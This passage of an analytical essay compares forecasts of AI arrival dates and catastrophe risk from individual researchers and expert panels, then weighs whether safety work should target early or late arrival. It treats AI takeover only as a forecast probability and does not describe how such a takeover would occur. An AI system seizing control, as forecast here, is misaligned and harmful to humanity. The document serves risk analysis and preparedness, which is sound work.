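Daniel Kokotajlo's latest forecast appears in a post by Lifland and colleagues from the same month. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. He and his co-authors now expect it in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. If such an arrival has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, as in the worked example, the chance of catastrophe from AI that arrives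 by then is 3.5% to 6.5%. If the danger is 40%, the chance is 14% to 26%. The assumed danger therefore affects the result more than the forecasters' disagreement about the date does. They didn't give a figure for this danger with their forecast, but they believe that companies are not on track to align the AI that replaces their researchers.

These dates have moved quickly. The Automated Coder is a less demanding milestone than replacing human researchers. In December 2025, Lifland's median for it was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would come after 2085, according to the AI Futures Project. By April, Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, he and his colleagues reported.

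The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August that it had not previously made this clear, and said that its forecasts describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. To predict when an AI will actually arrive, a reader also has to account for the chance of a slowdown. If an AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 40% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that date, the chance that it arrives before 2028 is 30%.

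In early 2026, Ord forecast the arrival of transformative AI with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. The interval ends around 2126, so he gives more than a 10% chance that it arrives after 2100 or never.

Steven Byrnes expects his new kind of AI to arrive later than Christiano expects a takeover, but he considers it far more dangerous than was assumed in the worked example. He thinks the missing method will probably come 5 to 25 years after mid-2025, and he puts the chance of doom at 90%. If "probably" means an 80% chance, spread evenly over those 20 years, the method has a 26% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 and a 54% chance of arriving between 2037 and mid-2050. If its arrival has a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chances of catastrophe are 23% in the first period and 49% in the second.

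| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Early 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% interval 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and co-authors | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, without a deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Byrnes | June 2025 | The new method that leads to superintelligence | Probably in 5 to 25 years, with a 90% chance of doom |
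| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence, without a slowdown | About one in three within a year |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | More like 10% than 1% within a year, and about 50% within three years at full speed |

Christiano expects gradual progress but sees extreme danger before 2030, while Byrnes expects a sudden jump but thinks catastrophe is about twice as likely after 2036 as before. This is the reverse of what their views on takeoff might suggest. They differ on timing because they disagree about language models. Christiano thinks the systems that companies are now building could become superintelligent within a year, while Byrnes thinks they never will.

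### What the panels expect

Larger groups of forecasters give much lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have good records of predicting world events. In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

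Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also reports what the experts expected if AI progress up to 2030 turned out to be slow or rapid. In September, the institute asked four leading AI models a similar question (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The table gives a figure for each period, found by subtracting each cumulative figure from the next. This is only approximate for medians, but it shows how the risk is spread across the periods.

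| Forecast | By 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 | Total by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 1.7% | 3% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 0.9% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.5% | 5.5% | 6.3% | 12.3% |
| Worked example | 3.6% | 7.1% | 4.9% | 15.7% |

The experts place 60% of the century's risk after 2050, compared with 32% in the worked example, partly because they expect powerful AI later. In a survey from April and May, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. AGI counts as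 having arrived only if most of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive this century. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance of AGI is therefore about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a slightly earlier median of 2047.

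Comparing the two surveys gives a rough estimate of the danger per arrival. Experts expect a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which implies a 5% risk per arrival. For the rest of the century, the figure is 3 in 40, or 7.5%. Both are below the worked example's 10% for gradual arrivals, and they don't fall over time, as they would if the experts expected preparation to make AI steadily safer. The comparison is crude because AI could cause a catastrophe before it qualifies as AGI, or decades afterwards.

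The experts think a catastrophe by 2050 is about five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, and a catastrophe by 2030 about 12 times as likely. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress gives governments and society less time to adapt. This fits the idea that a sudden arrival is more dangerous, but it isn't direct evidence for the worked example's fourfold difference. The fivefold difference partly reflects whether powerful AI exists at all, because in the institute's slow scenario AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at intellectual and physical work.

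The four AI models' median forecast for 2100 was more than twice as high as the experts'. For 2050, the models disagreed a good deal, with forecasts ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%, which the median doesn't show. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, an AI model matched superforecasters on its benchmark of forecasting questions in July 2026. That is a reason to take the models' forecasts seriously for the next few months, but nobody has been able to test their forecasts for 2100.

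### Why the figures differ so much

Christiano's 50% chance of an AI takeover by late 2029 is more than 150 times the experts' 0.3% chance of a catastrophe by 2030. Part of the gap arises because they are predicting different events. The institute counts an event as a catastrophe only if it kills more than 800 million people within five years, whereas Christiano would count a takeover even if nobody died. His figure also assumes development at full speed. But he thinks a takeover would quite likely kill many people, and even if progress is rapid, the experts' figure is only 1% by 2030, so the differences in definition and assumed speed can't explain most of the gap.

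Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, including cyberattacks and loss of privacy, and judged that 18 had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) says the panel defined catastrophic as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single very costly cyberattack could meet that definition, so the finding that 18 risks could be catastrophic by 2030 doesn't contradict a 0.3% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity.

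Older surveys have the same difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament between June and October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports median forecasts of the risk by 2100 from all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics. Experts gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%.

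In the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains. This condition is very hard to meet, because people on remote islands might survive almost anything. A takeover that left a million people alive under machine control would not have counted.

In 2026, the institute's experts gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, half the 20% given by the tournament's experts. The tournament recruited specialists in several kinds of existential risk, while the newer panel consists mostly of people who work on AI or its effects, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

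Panels also have a poor record on the speed of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

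The institute's own survey contains a small example. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel also answered the survey months before METR's report on Anthropic and the autumn's results in mathematics.

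If a reader corrected for this by moving all the experts' dates ten years earlier, the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 would rise from 40% to about 53%. If AGI still had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe by 2050 would rise from 2% to only 2.7%. Earlier dates alone therefore can't bring the panel's estimate close to Christiano's. Most of the remaining difference is about how likely AGI is to cause a catastrophe once it arrives, which Todd's scoring can't test because AGI hasn't arrived yet.

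### Whether to concentrate on early arrival

People who want to reduce the risk have to decide which decade to prepare for. Ord compares a government that assumes its preferred date to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He wants governments, academics and the public to do much more to protect themselves against an early arrival.

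But Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone too far the other way. Some of the most valuable projects, such as founding a research field or training a new generation of specialists, take five years or more to produce results. He gives AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a five-year project keeps about 80% of its value. If it was several times as good as the next best option before this discount, it is still the best. He guesses that this would be true about half the time for people whose best option takes 5 to 10 years.

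He applies the argument mainly to the community as a whole. A good portfolio would contain some work that is useful only if AI arrives soon and some that is useful only if it arrives late, with different people doing each. People preparing for later dates should avoid plans that depend on today's politicians and companies, because those may have changed by 2035.

One commenter on Ord's essay accepted most of his points about uncertainty but argued that most people should still focus on early arrival. The commenter gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. If automation ends a project's usefulness, those odds halve the expected value of a five-year project.

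The commenter also thought that work aimed at early dates achieves more per hour, because few people are doing it yet and it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like the present. The commenter believed that early arrivals are more dangerous and that work usually makes more difference in dangerous situations. The commenter expected work aimed at early dates to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, and work aimed at late dates to carry over less well if AI comes early.

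If every doubling of the effort devoted to a period prevents the same additional share of that period's catastrophes, the best plan in the worked example is to divide effort in proportion to the chance of catastrophe, with 47% for 2027 to 2036, 21% for 2037 to 2050 and 32% for the rest of the century. If a given amount of effort prevents twice as large a share of the early catastrophes, the first period should get 64% instead.

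In the example, later arrivals are more dangerous than early ones, contrary to the commenter's claim. An average arrival before 2037 has a 14% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 20% afterwards, because more of the later arrivals are sudden. The claim becomes true if the danger halves every 20 years for both routes. The first period then has 67% of the risk and should get 67% of the effort, even if each hour of work achieves no more in that period than it would later. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether the world will use extra time well, which Ord doubts in some of his scenarios.

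Others objected that the choice between early and late is too simple. One reader of Ord's essay thought people were doing too much research on how to align AI and too little on how to delay it. Another pointed out that companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify building powerful AI themselves, arguing that careful people should get there first. If so, focusing on early arrival can make AI arrive sooner. The commenter who favoured early work did not settle either point. The question affects the calculation because work that speeds up AI changes the probabilities the plan started from.

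Neither Ord nor the commenter thinks people should wait for certainty, and Ord accepts that work done now has an extra advantage because the field is small and will probably grow. They disagree mainly about how large that advantage is and whether people already in the field are neglecting slow projects.

### Preparing for a takeoff without warning

A gradual takeoff gives people a chance to respond to what they see. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 50% chance that it comes by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance by that year. Some panel members expected such an event to lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

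A sudden takeoff might offer no such chance. A disaster caused by language models could still lead to laws that also cover a new method, but the new method might attract no attention until it was nearly superintelligent. Ord argues that uncertainty about dates probably won't disappear until AI is about to transform the world, when only "knee-jerk" responses will be possible. His point applies to any takeoff, but most strongly to an unexpected one.

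Suppose a programme of research and security work takes three years and, once finished, halves the danger of a sudden arrival. In the worked example, sudden arrivals account for an 8.5% chance of catastrophe by 2100. Starting the programme in January 2027 would remove 3.7 percentage points of that, while starting in 2037 would remove 2.5 points, as seen from today. Starting only after clear signs that the new method works would remove nothing, because Byrnes expects superintelligence within two years of those signs. If a gradual takeoff gives at least three years of warning, waiting for that warning would not add to the risk from a gradual takeoff.

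Some early work may prove useless because nobody knows what the new method will look like. For example, research on controlling language models might not apply to an AI that learns like a brain. A forecaster who gave the programme a one-in-three chance of fitting the new method would expect it to remove about 1.2 points instead of 3.7. That is still more than waiting would achieve, but the same effort might do more good if spent preparing for gradual arrival.

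Some safety measures don't depend on which AI method leads to a takeoff. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He told Patel that if a company paused for safety during a rapid takeoff, somebody might steal its models or the techniques for building them, and a rival could then continue without it. Constantin reports that Christiano thinks fixing this would take at least several months and possibly 6 to 12. Byrnes expects at most two years of warning, and 6 to 12 months would use up a quarter to a half of that. A company that waited for the new method to become impressive would therefore have little time left for anything else.
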